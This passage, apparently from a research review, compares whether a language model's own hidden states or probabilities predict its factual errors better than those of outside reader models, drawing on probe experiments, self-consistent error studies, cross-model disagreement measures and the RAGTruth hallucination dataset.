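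Shrivastava and colleagues could measure both probabilities and stated confidence for two models. Llama 2 70B's probabilities had an AUC of 0.738 for its own answers, while its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.548. For text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 that Manakul and colleagues used, the figures were 0.717 and 0.504. Together, the papers suggest that a writer's own probabilities are the best guide to its errors, followed by an outsider's probabilities and then the writer's stated confidence. GPT-4's own probabilities were not available, so ranking them first is an inference. The tasks also differed, and the differences in style that hurt an outsider's probabilities on long passages don't affect them in a multiple-choice test.

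Shrivastava and colleagues also examined why a weaker model's confidence would help predict whether GPT-4 is correct. Llama 2 70B tended to get the same questions right as GPT-4, with a correlation of 0.39. The correlation was 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter version, which was a worse substitute. Llama 2 was apparently less confident on hard questions, many of which were also hard for GPT-4.

### Public and private information in a hidden state

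That overlap became the centre of an experiment on hidden states in April 2026. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, describe a model's hidden state for a question as

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

where ⊕ means that the two parts are combined. The public part contains features of the question that any model can work out, such as its topic and the kinds of names in it. The private part is specific to one model and includes, for example, whether that model has managed to retrieve the fact. The researchers don't try to split the vector into these parts. They estimate what the private part is worth by comparing probes.

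Every probe predicts whether a particular writer will answer a question correctly. A self-probe uses the writer's own hidden states, and an external probe uses another model's hidden states for the same question. Both train on the same labels. The "premium gap" is the self-probe's AUC minus the best external probe's. If it is clearly above zero, the writer's hidden states contain evidence about its errors that the outside models' states lack.

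The three writers were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and each also served as an outside model for the other two. The questions came from three factual datasets (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K). HotpotQA normally comes with documents, but the team left these out so that the models had to rely on memory. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each gave one fixed answer to each question.

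The team trained a separate linear probe on the hidden state of the question's last token at every fifth layer, then averaged the AUCs. They repeated the experiment with small neural networks as probes and got similar results.

They also trained probes on a text-embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. An embedding model turns text into a vector for uses such as search and does not write answers. Since it has no successes or failures of its own at answering questions, its probe gives an idea of how much the public features alone can predict.

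### Full test sets

On the full test sets, there was little or no premium gap. In mathematics, the embedding model and the other language models predicted a writer's success as well as its own hidden states did. On factual questions, self-probes had a small advantage over the embedding model, but for Qwen and Llama they were no better than the best probe on another language model. Gemma's self-probe was better, but Gemma's hidden states were also unusually good at predicting the other models' success, so its lead may come from a better representation of questions in general.

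Much of the probes' success in predicting whether a model would answer correctly evidently came from which people and things the question mentioned. The team reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses A, B, and C", and trained new probes on the writer's hidden states for this sentence. These probes kept 54% of the above-chance AUC on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the AUC fell to chance, because a phrase such as "savings account" does not indicate how hard the sum is.

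### How agreement can hide private information

Ashuach and colleagues argue that these results can't rule out private information, because the models succeed and fail on many of the same questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions and get the same result on 80 of them. One probe uses A's hidden states, another uses B's, and both predict whether A is right. The table gives the number of correct predictions.

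| Probe | 80 questions with the same result | 20 questions with different results | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A's hidden states | 61 | 11 | 72 |
| On B's hidden states | 64 | 8 | 72 |

The probes tie over all 100 questions, but A's hidden states may still contain information that B's lack. The probe on B works largely by detecting whether B will be right. On the 80 questions where A and B are both right or both wrong, this also predicts whether A will be right. On the other 20, the probe is wrong about A whenever it is right about B. It is right about B on 12 of them and therefore about A on only 8, while the probe on A is right on 11.

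To remove the advantage that probes gain from agreement between models, Ashuach and colleagues tested them on disagreement subsets, which contain only the questions that one model in a pair answered correctly and the other answered wrongly. The TriviaQA subsets contained between 1,588 and 2,320 of the 10,000 questions, depending on the pair.

The probes were still trained on all the questions, not just the disagreement subset. In that subset, A is right exactly when B is wrong. A probe on B trained only on that subset could have learned to predict whether B was right and reversed the answer, which would have been a perfect substitute for information about A.

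### The gap on factual questions

On the disagreement subsets, the self-probe beat the external probes in all nine factual settings (three writers on three sets of questions). The differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There was no gap in mathematics.

The paper puts the factual gap at about 5%, but this is not 5 points of AUC. It is the share of the external probe's distance from a perfect score that the self-probe makes up:

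(AUC_self − AUC_external) / (1 − AUC_external)

If the external probe has an AUC of 0.500 and the self-probe has 0.534, the relative gap is 0.034/0.500, or 6.8%. In a version of the test that included a 32-billion-parameter model among the outside models, the three writers' self-probes led by 0.015 to 0.034 of AUC. Those leads and the percentages reported with them imply that the self-probes' AUCs were only about 0.50 to 0.57. At the best layers, the leads were 0.030 to 0.081, but the self-probes' AUCs stayed below 0.60. The private signal is real in these tests, but even on the questions that best reveal it, the self-probes do only slightly better than guessing.

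Ashuach and colleagues expected low AUCs here, because models tend to disagree about facts they have only partly learned. The models' answers to questions about those facts are less stable and harder to predict from any hidden state.

The pattern across layers makes an accidental result less likely. For factual questions, the gap is close to zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive between about 25% and 40% of the way through the model, and then grows. Other research places the recall of facts in the middle layers, so traces of successful or failed recall should begin to appear there. In mathematics, no gap emerges at any depth. The researchers suggest that a problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which every model can detect. The evidence for this is better on MATH, which has more than 2,500 problems in each disagreement subset, than on GSM1K, which has 142 to 216.

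One objection is that the questions in the disagreement subsets are harder than average, and self-probes may simply cope better with hard questions. Ashuach and colleagues reply that extra difficulty should have hurt all the probes about equally, but the external probes lost more. This does not quite settle the matter, because the objection is precisely that difficulty hurts self-probes less. Stronger replies are that the gap grows with depth and that it is absent in mathematics, where a general effect of difficulty would probably also have appeared.

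The size of the gap is harder to interpret. In the example above, a probe with no useful information about the 20 disputed questions would get about 10 right. The probe on A got 11 and the probe on B got 8, so only one question of the three-question gap comes from A's private information. The other two come from B's private information, which misled its probe. The real data may contain the same effect, since several of the external probes' implied AUCs are slightly below 0.5.

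Even a misleading signal is evidence that models have private information, because the reader's hidden states could not mislead the probe in this way if they contained nothing specific to the reader. But testing only on cases where the models disagree overstates what a user loses by probing the reader instead of the writer. The full test sets measure that loss better, because a user has to judge all of the writer's answers, and across all of them the reader's own signal helps more often than it misleads. On the full factual sets, with the 32-billion-parameter model included, Gemma's self-probe led the best outside reader by about 0.02, while the other two writers' self-probes were level with the best outside reader or slightly behind it.

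Those small losses depend on how often the models agree. The three models in the experiment are similar in size and ability. If a writer answers 95% of questions correctly and a reader answers 60% correctly, they can agree on at most 65% of them. The reader's chance of answering correctly would then be a much worse proxy for the writer's, and the loss could be larger.

### The opposing result

Seven months earlier, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had concluded in *Generalized Correctness Models* that models have little or no private information about whether their answers are correct. They used low-rank adapters to train whole models, rather than probes, to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named model would answer a question correctly, and took the probability of "yes" as the score. In a second version, the predicting model also saw the named model's full response.

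The roughly 10,000 training questions and 3,500 test questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The main comparison used two models with the same number of layers and the same hidden-state length, so that the adapters should have worked about equally well in both.

| Predicting model | Answering model | AUC, question only | AUC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
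| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Qwen predicted Llama's success slightly better than Llama did when the predictor saw only the question, and far better when it also saw the response. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which lets it recognize more of Llama's wrong answers. Qwen answers 83.5% of the MMLU questions correctly, and Llama answers 78.3%.

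Training might have hidden private information that the models had at the start, so the team also tested models without training. Five smaller models each judged whether the answers from all five were correct. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own. Its AUC was lower for its own answers (0.79) than for those of the other four models (0.82 to 0.84), whereas a strong private signal would have made it higher.

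Information about past results did help. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, with the name of the answering model in the prompt. Its average AUC on MMLU was 0.866, against 0.825 for predictors that each learned from one model's record. It even predicted Qwen3-8B's own success better (0.867) than a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record (0.835). They conclude that judging correctness is a general skill that a model can learn from many models' mistakes.

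Ashuach and colleagues answer that tests on full sets of questions can't show that private information is absent. They got the same null result on their full sets, and the gap appeared only when they removed the questions on which the models agreed. Xiao and colleagues did not separate those questions, but they noticed the overlap. Their predictor trained on eight models was better even without being given a response, which they attributed to models answering many of the same questions correctly.

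This is a good rebuttal of the claim that models have no private information. The practical finding still holds, because over a whole set of questions an outsider with more knowledge can match or beat the writer at predicting the writer's errors. The experiments also differ in that Xiao and colleagues altered the models and used their final yes-or-no output, while Ashuach and colleagues left the models unchanged and read single hidden states.

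The question-only figures of Xiao and colleagues may show a slight advantage for models predicting their own answers. Qwen is the better predictor overall, which obscures any such advantage, but averaging over both models removes most of that effect. Self-prediction then has a mean AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.743 for cross-prediction. For the smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the means are 0.729 and 0.720. These differences are small enough to be noise, but both are in the direction that Ashuach and colleagues would expect.

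### Other tests of self-knowledge

Researchers have looked for private information in other kinds of prediction, with mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute about models trained to predict behaviour in hypothetical situations. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained to predict the first, and argued that the first model was drawing on its own internal states. Song and colleagues replied that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself. After accounting for similarity, they found no further advantage in self-prediction.

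If Song and colleagues are right, private information is a matter of degree, and a reader that closely resembles the writer would recover more of it than an unrelated reader would. The main experiment of Ashuach and colleagues can't test this because its three models each come from a different family.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage for self-knowledge. A model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting what it would do in other cases than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

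A newer test used linear probes, as Ashuach and colleagues did, but on models that process both images and text. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) predicted three models' accuracy on different kinds of visual tasks from hidden states recorded before the models solved anything. In the most favourable case, a probe on the model's own states had a partial correlation of 0.44 with its accuracy, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 for probes on the other two models. The 95% interval for the 0.09 lead ran from −0.11 to 0.28, which is compatible with either no advantage or a fairly large one. The test also averaged over whole kinds of task, which would hide a failure to recall a particular fact.

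### Reading the question and reading the answer

Ashuach and colleagues apply all their probes to the question, before any answer exists. An open model that checks a closed model's text also reads the answer, so their result is only indirect evidence about this kind of checking.

The writer's answer reveals some of the information that only its hidden states held at the end of the question. The writers in the experiment always chose the most likely token, so their hidden states over the question already determined their answers. An outside model that reads only "What is the capital of Australia?" can't determine whether the writer will answer "Canberra" or "Sydney". Once the writer answers "Sydney", any reader that has learned the right answer can detect the error. If the writer answers "Canberra", the text doesn't show whether it recalled the city or guessed, but a detector of factual hallucinations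 doesn't need that information because the answer is true either way. The writer's uncertainty would be useful evidence when the reader has not learned the fact.

When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B was right, its AUC was 0.735 from the question alone, 0.810 with the letter of the chosen answer and 0.857 with the full response. The total gain of 0.12 is several times the layer-averaged gap that Ashuach and colleagues found, although the questions and methods differ. Including the response also removed the slight advantage of self-prediction. The average AUC was then 0.813 for self-prediction and 0.830 for cross-prediction with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and 0.783 and 0.797 with the two smaller models. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) likewise found that, in some set-ups, an outside model located fabricated spans in finished text better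 than the writer's own hidden states did.

An outside model reading finished text does not always detect hallucinations better than the model that wrote it. GPT-3's probabilities outperformed LLaMA's on complete passages, and Mrykhin and Malykh's detectors, which also read answers, generally did best on answers from their own model. A model also produces new hidden states at every token as it writes an answer, and these may contain evidence of uncertainty that was not present at the end of the question.

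A more direct test would use disagreement subsets again, with probes that read the answer's tokens. For short answers, this only requires changing where the probes read. Long answers are harder to test because a biography contains dozens of names and dates, and the reader has not generated its own version of any of them. To find where the two models disagree, researchers would first have to turn each span into a question and have the reader answer it.

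## The view that a different model catches errors the writer cannot see

When a model is confident in a false answer, it gives that answer a high probability and repeats it each time it is asked, so a detector that looks for doubt misses the error. A model with different training may have learned the right answer, or may at least give the false one a low probability. If so, a probe on that model's hidden states as it reads the text could detect errors better than a probe on the writer's own hidden states, especially errors the writer makes with confidence.

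*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models sometimes hallucinate with high certainty even when they have learned the correct answer, and that they repeat the same hallucinations in different settings. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests why the model's own hidden states might fail to reveal such errors. It distinguishes hallucinations that have no basis in what a model has learned from those that follow a strong but misleading association. The second kind arises in much the same way as a recalled fact, so its hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers.

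### Errors that a model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, May 2025) defines confident errors precisely. It compares a model's greedy answer, built by always choosing the most likely token, with 15 more answers sampled with some randomness. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples share its meaning, and an inconsistent error if even one differs. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other.

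When asked for the lightest of the widely used structural metals, a model kept answering aluminium instead of magnesium. Tan and colleagues also found this mistake on blogs. Asked which moon appears when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun, a model kept answering "new moon" instead of "full moon".

The table gives error counts on TriviaQA for some of the models they tested. The last column is calculated from the counts.

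| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay stable or increase as models grow. This holds over the size range as a whole, although both model families made fewer of these errors at the largest size than at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell much faster, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of those that remained. The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling. It drops steeply over the first few samples and levels off after about ten, and more randomness would presumably have turned some of these errors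 into inconsistent ones.

### How detectors fail on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four writers. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one set and all inconsistent errors in the other. The two sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct ones.

They tried four kinds of detector, all using only the writer. The first averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second asked the writer whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true". The third was semantic entropy, which Obeso and colleagues also tried, and it used ten new samples. The fourth was a probe, here a small neural network, on the hidden state of the answer's last token. The AUCs below are for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

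| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Writer's own verdict | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition because the test set contains only errors whose samples all agreed. The entropy of these errors is close to zero, and no correct answer can score much lower. Token probability has a similar problem because an answer that a model always repeats tends to have a high probability.

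The probe's decline is better evidence, since the way these errors were selected does not force their hidden states to resemble those of correct answers. But across the four writers, probes trained and tested on the same dataset still had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. The writer's hidden states therefore still contain a good deal of evidence about errors that its answers do not reveal.

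### Adding a reader's score to the writer's

Tan and colleagues then passed each question and answer through a second model and trained another probe on that model's hidden states. They combined the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) · s_writer + λ · s_reader

The weight λ, chosen on separate validation data, runs from 0 (only the writer's probe) to 1 (only the reader's). If the writer's probe scores a wrong answer at 0.2 and the reader's scores it at 0.9, the combined score at λ = 0.5 is 0.55.

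The next table gives AUCs on self-consistent errors for probes trained on the other dataset. Each pair lists the AUC of the writer's probe alone, then that of the combined score.

| Writer | Reader | SciQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.729 → 0.829 | 0.740 → 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.749 → 0.821 | 0.773 → 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.743 → 0.793 | 0.787 → 0.875 |
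| Mistral-12B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.777 → 0.846 | 0.693 → 0.787 |

Every writer gained, by 0.05 to 0.10. When the probes trained and tested on the same dataset, the gains were 0.015 to 0.082.

The reader seems to help with errors in general, and the evidence that it helps especially with confident (self-consistent) errors is weaker than the raw figures suggest. Gains in AUC points were usually larger on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones, but the writer's probe was already so good on inconsistent errors that there was less room to improve. As a share of the distance to a perfect AUC, the gains in the cross-dataset tests averaged 32% on self-consistent errors and 29% on inconsistent ones.

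All the readers in the table are larger than their writers, so they may do better because they contain more knowledge, not because they are different models. A comparison of two smaller readers controls for this a little better. Used alone, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B were almost equally good at judging answers by Qwen2.5-7B, with AUCs of about 0.813 on SciQ's self-consistent errors. Adding the Llama reader raised the writer's AUC from 0.825 to 0.845, while adding the Qwen reader raised it only to 0.836. Llama may have helped more because a reader from another family is less likely to repeat the writer's mistakes, but a gap of 0.01 in one test could also be chance.

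The combined score needs the writer's hidden states, so only the developer can compute it for a closed model. With λ fixed at 1, the score depends only on the reader. With this setting, in the same test, readers with 70 billion parameters or more beat the writer's own probe, and the two small readers did slightly worse than the probe.

### How often two models share an error

The method is based on the observation that models seldom share self-consistent errors. In their preprint, Tan and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. In the published version, the overlap for errors by Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 5.4%, with Llama-3.1-70B on TriviaQA, to 28.7%, with Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ.

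These numbers seem hard to reconcile with Ashuach and colleagues' finding that two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and are both right or both wrong on 80%. Then both are wrong on 30%, and each is wrong alone on another 10%. The second model therefore fails on three quarters of the questions the first gets wrong.

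The overlap in self-consistent errors is much lower because the condition is stricter. The second model must give the same wrong answer in all its samples. Suppose a writer makes 100 self-consistent errors and a reader answers the same questions as follows.

| Reader's own answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 25 |
| Wrong, but different from the writer's | 45 |
| The writer's wrong answer in some samples | 20 |
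| The writer's wrong answer every time | 10 |

The overlap is 10%, although the reader knows only 25 of the answers. It can reject the writer's answer outright on those 25. On the 45 where it would give a different wrong answer, it may still assign the writer's answer a low probability. It will probably miss most of the last ten. A low overlap therefore means that the reader rarely makes the same errors as the writer, which helps detection, but it is weak evidence of how often the reader has the right answer.

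A looser measure gives much higher overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The average across pairs was 42% on questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard and 60% on those from HELM, another collection of benchmarks. Both figures are at least about double the baseline. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, so open questions should produce less overlap. More accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer. This counts against the view in the long run, because a reader that has learned the same misconception as the writer will miss the error.

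Tan and colleagues propose misconceptions on the web as one cause of self-consistent errors. Developers train their models on much the same web pages, so errors like the one about aluminium should be among those that models share most often. A different reader is more useful for catching errors that come from one model's particular training.

### Disagreement between models' outputs

Two other groups tested whether a second model can expose confident errors without using hidden states. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, had several models answer the same question and compared the meanings of their answers. They measured disagreement as

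disagreement = (average similarity among the writer's answers) − (average similarity between the writer's answers and the other models')

If the writer always answers "Sydney" and the others always answer "Canberra", the first average is 1 and the second is low, so disagreement is high. If the writer's own answers vary widely, the first average is low as well, and disagreement with the others adds less.

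With five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, disagreement was higher on wrong answers than on right ones. The difference was clearest where the writer was most consistent, and it persisted in the 5% of cases where the writers' answers varied least. This directly supports the idea that a second model helps most with confident errors. Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on factual questions, where adding disagreement to the usual consistency measure also improved the AUC. However, the method needs fresh answers from every model, including the writer.

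Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, needed only one finished answer. The reader processes the question and answer in a single forward pass, and the score comes from its output probabilities. There is no probe and no labelled training data. Their main measure, cross-model perplexity, is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_reader(tₖ))

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_reader(tₖ) is the probability the reader gives to token k after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its CMP is 10. An answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9 scores 1.1. Their other measure, cross-model entropy (CME), is the reader's average entropy at the same positions. It depends on how widely the reader spreads its probability, whichever token the writer chose.

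On MMLU, CMP had a mean AUC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the writer's own entropy. CMP was highest when only the writer was wrong. For one pair, CMP in those cases was about nine times its average in the other cases, while the writer's entropy hardly changed.

Part of that lead comes from the choice of writers. In four pairs the writer was Gemma 3 270M, which scored 24% on four-option questions, about what guessing would produce, so its own uncertainty could hardly be informative. Among the six pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the advantage came from the two in which the writer was OLMo-3-7B, whose entropy predicted its errors no better than chance. In the other four, CMP averaged 0.69 and the writer's entropy averaged 0.70.

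The advantage also disappeared on TriviaQA without supporting documents, where the writer's entropy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.75 for CMP and 0.74 for CME. The writer's entropy beat both of the reader's measures in 6 of 15 pairs. The table lists four of these pairs, then two in which the reader did better.

| Writer | Reader | Writer's entropy | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 0.823 | 0.748 | 0.625 |
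| Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | 0.823 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | 0.851 | 0.597 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.840 | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mistral-7B | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.883 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 0.840 | 0.938 | 0.814 |

Gorbett and Jana attribute the failures to shared gaps in knowledge. A reader that lacks the same information as the writer has no basis for disagreeing with it. They found that a reader with a larger lead in accuracy over the writer helped on TriviaQA but not on MMLU. Differences in wording are also a problem, as they were when Manakul and colleagues used open models to read GPT-3's passages. MMLU avoids this problem because its answers are single letters.

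CMP partly measures whether the reader would have given the same answer as the writer. In pairs where the reader was clearly more accurate, having the reader answer the question and comparing the two answers gave an AUC of 0.76 on MMLU, compared with 0.75 for CMP. On school mathematics problems, comparing answers scored 0.90 and CMP scored 0.62. Comparing answers takes more computation because the reader has to generate an answer. It is also hard to apply to a biography, where the reader would choose different facts to mention.

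These results are based on probabilities, so they don't show how a probe on a reader would compare with a probe on the writer. The writer's entropy is a weaker baseline than the probes of Tan and colleagues, which had AUCs of about 0.9 on inconsistent errors. Every reader was also at least as accurate as its writer, whereas a reader used to check a leading closed model will often be weaker than that model.

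### Marking where a fabrication starts

Gupta and Buscaldi returned to hidden states in *External Observers May See More Clearly* and asked whether an outside model could find the exact token where a fabrication starts. They labeled each token in an answer B if it began a fabricated span, I if it continued one, and O if it was outside any such span. If a tokenizer splits the invented name "Étienne Valcourt" into four tokens, those tokens are labeled B, I, I, I. The words "joined her laboratory in" are all O, and the invented year "1909" starts a new span with B.

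For each token, they joined the outputs of five attention steps and five feed-forward steps into one long vector. They chose the layers where the average vectors for fabricated and other tokens differed most in direction. This choice may not matter much, because a random set of layers did as well or better in one check.

They trained five classifiers on these vectors. The simplest, a five-layer network, labels each token separately. The second, a BiLSTM, also uses neighbouring tokens, because it passes information along the sequence in both directions. The third adds a conditional random field (CRF) to the BiLSTM, which scores whole sequences of labels and so avoids impossible ones, such as an I right after an O. The fourth adds an attention step to the BiLSTM and CRF, and the fifth replaces the BiLSTM with BERT, an older pretrained language model.

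Beginnings are hard to find because they are rare. They made up 2.4% of the test tokens in answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 2.2% in answers by TinyLlama, and 0.48% (57 of 11,914) in answers by Mistral-7B. A detector that found all 57 and wrongly flagged 1% of the other tokens would raise 119 false alarms, so only about a third of its flags would be right.

The evidence at the start of a hallucinated span can still be strong. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) computed the writers' output probabilities for answers in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. The writer's entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated span from ordinary tokens with an AUC near 0.8, but the AUC for later tokens in the span was only slightly above 0.5. Once a model has written the start of an invented phrase,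 the rest may be quite predictable. An outside reader cannot recover the writer's uncertainty before it picks a token, but a BiLSTM reading the finished text can use later tokens to recognise where a hallucinated span starts.

### Outside readers compared with the writer

Gupta and Buscaldi compared self-reading with cross-reading on texts by SmolLM2 and Mistral-7B. The table gives F1 for beginnings, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged tokens that are real beginnings and R is the share of real beginnings that the classifier flags.

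| Writer | Reader | Token by token | BiLSTM | BiLSTM + CRF | With attention | BERT + CRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | itself | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| SmolLM2 | Qwen 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM2 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| SmolLM2 | Gemma 4 E2B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | itself | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
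| Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | SmolLM2 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

On text written by SmolLM2, detection worked better with a different model as the reader than with SmolLM2 in 14 of 15 comparisons. An older kind of detector, which uses attention patterns, also did better with Gemma 2 as the reader than with SmolLM2, so the gain does not depend on one kind of feature.

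The outside readers were more capable than SmolLM2, which could explain their advantage. Gupta and Buscaldi acknowledge this objection and answer it with the reverse test, in which SmolLM2 read text written by the much larger Mistral-7B. They scored this test by the area under the precision-recall curve, as Manakul and colleagues did for GPT-3's sentences.

| Reader of Mistral-7B's text | Token by token | BiLSTM | BiLSTM + CRF | With attention | BERT + CRF |
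|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 0.130 | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.242 | 0.079 |
| Mistral-7B itself | 0.172 | 0.205 | 0.172 | 0.221 | 0.043 |

On this measure, a random ranking scores only 0.005, the share of tokens that are beginnings, so these values are better than guessing, although they would be far worse than guessing as ordinary AUCs. One classifier for SmolLM2's own text had an ordinary AUC of 0.895 but a precision-recall area of only 0.362.

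The smaller reader's best result, 0.242, is slightly above Mistral's best, 0.221. With 57 beginnings, the standard error of either figure is roughly 0.06, almost three times the difference between them. Each result also comes from a single random seed, so it is unknown how much retraining the classifiers would change it. SmolLM2 scored higher than Mistral with the three classifiers that include a CRF and lower with the other two. On F1, it at best tied Mistral's self-reading.

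The comparison was also slightly uneven because Gupta and Buscaldi increased the weight of the rare B label before the CRF chose its labels in cross-reading, but not when Mistral read its own text. This could have changed F1 and perhaps the other measure. They also ran Mistral with its weights rounded to 8 bits, which may have made its hidden states slightly less precise.

Gupta and Buscaldi present the test as preliminary evidence that another model can detect a writer's errors better than the writer can. The data support only the more modest conclusion that a reader with a quarter of the writer's parameters did about as well as the writer. This is still useful for checking a closed model, and it would be hard to explain if most of the evidence lay in the writer's own hidden states. But Mistral's answers came from RAGTruth, where each answer should follow from a supplied document, so a small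 reader needs less factual knowledge than it would to check a biography from memory.

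## When the source document is given to the reader

When a writer model summarises an article or answers from retrieved passages, the reader model can look for source hallucinations by comparing the output with the document. For example, if the document gives 1891 as the year Marie Curie left Warsaw and the output gives 1893, the reader can detect the mismatch without having learned the date.

When the reader has the source document, the document and the answer together determine the label, apart from annotators' mistakes, so the writer's hidden states cannot add information about it. They could still make the right label easier to find. For example, Snel and Oh found that models writing from documents tended to be uncertain at the first token of a hallucinated span. Those who think the writer holds private information should therefore expect a smaller loss from cross-reading here than on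 trivia questions, though not necessarily zero.

In an early comparison, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, Llama-2-13B summarised news articles, continued conversations using a supplied fact and described restaurants from lists of attributes. The researchers trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-13B, and on those of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B as they read the same texts, and found no statistically significant difference in detection. All three models belong to one family, however, which makes this an easy case for using one model to detect another's hallucinations.

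### The RAGTruth answers and their labels

Most of the later evidence comes from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the collection that supplied Mistral's answers in Gupta and Buscaldi's test. Niu, Wu and colleagues gave six models the same 2,965 tasks. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp records and customer reviews, and summarised news articles. The six were two closed OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with Mistral-7B and Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They produced 17,790 answers, averaging 131 words.

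Two annotators marked the hallucinated words in each answer, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably. Their agreement was 91.8% for whole answers and 78.8% for the marked spans. In one example, a passage recommends 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer gives 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures, which the annotators marked as a conflict. Unsupported additions were much more common than conflicts.

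Overall, 43% of the answers contained at least one hallucination. The share was 69% for the Yelp descriptions and about 30% for the other two tasks. It also varied by writer, from about 14% for the two OpenAI models to 66% for Mistral-7B.

True statements count as hallucinations here if the source does not support them, such as an answer that a restaurant takes credit cards when nothing in its record indicates this. Treating an empty field as a "no" also counts, such as saying there is no Wi-Fi when the record leaves that field blank. Niu and colleagues tagged both kinds so that others could treat them differently. A probe trained on the standard labels learns these conventions along with the more obvious mismatches.

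### A probe at the final full stop

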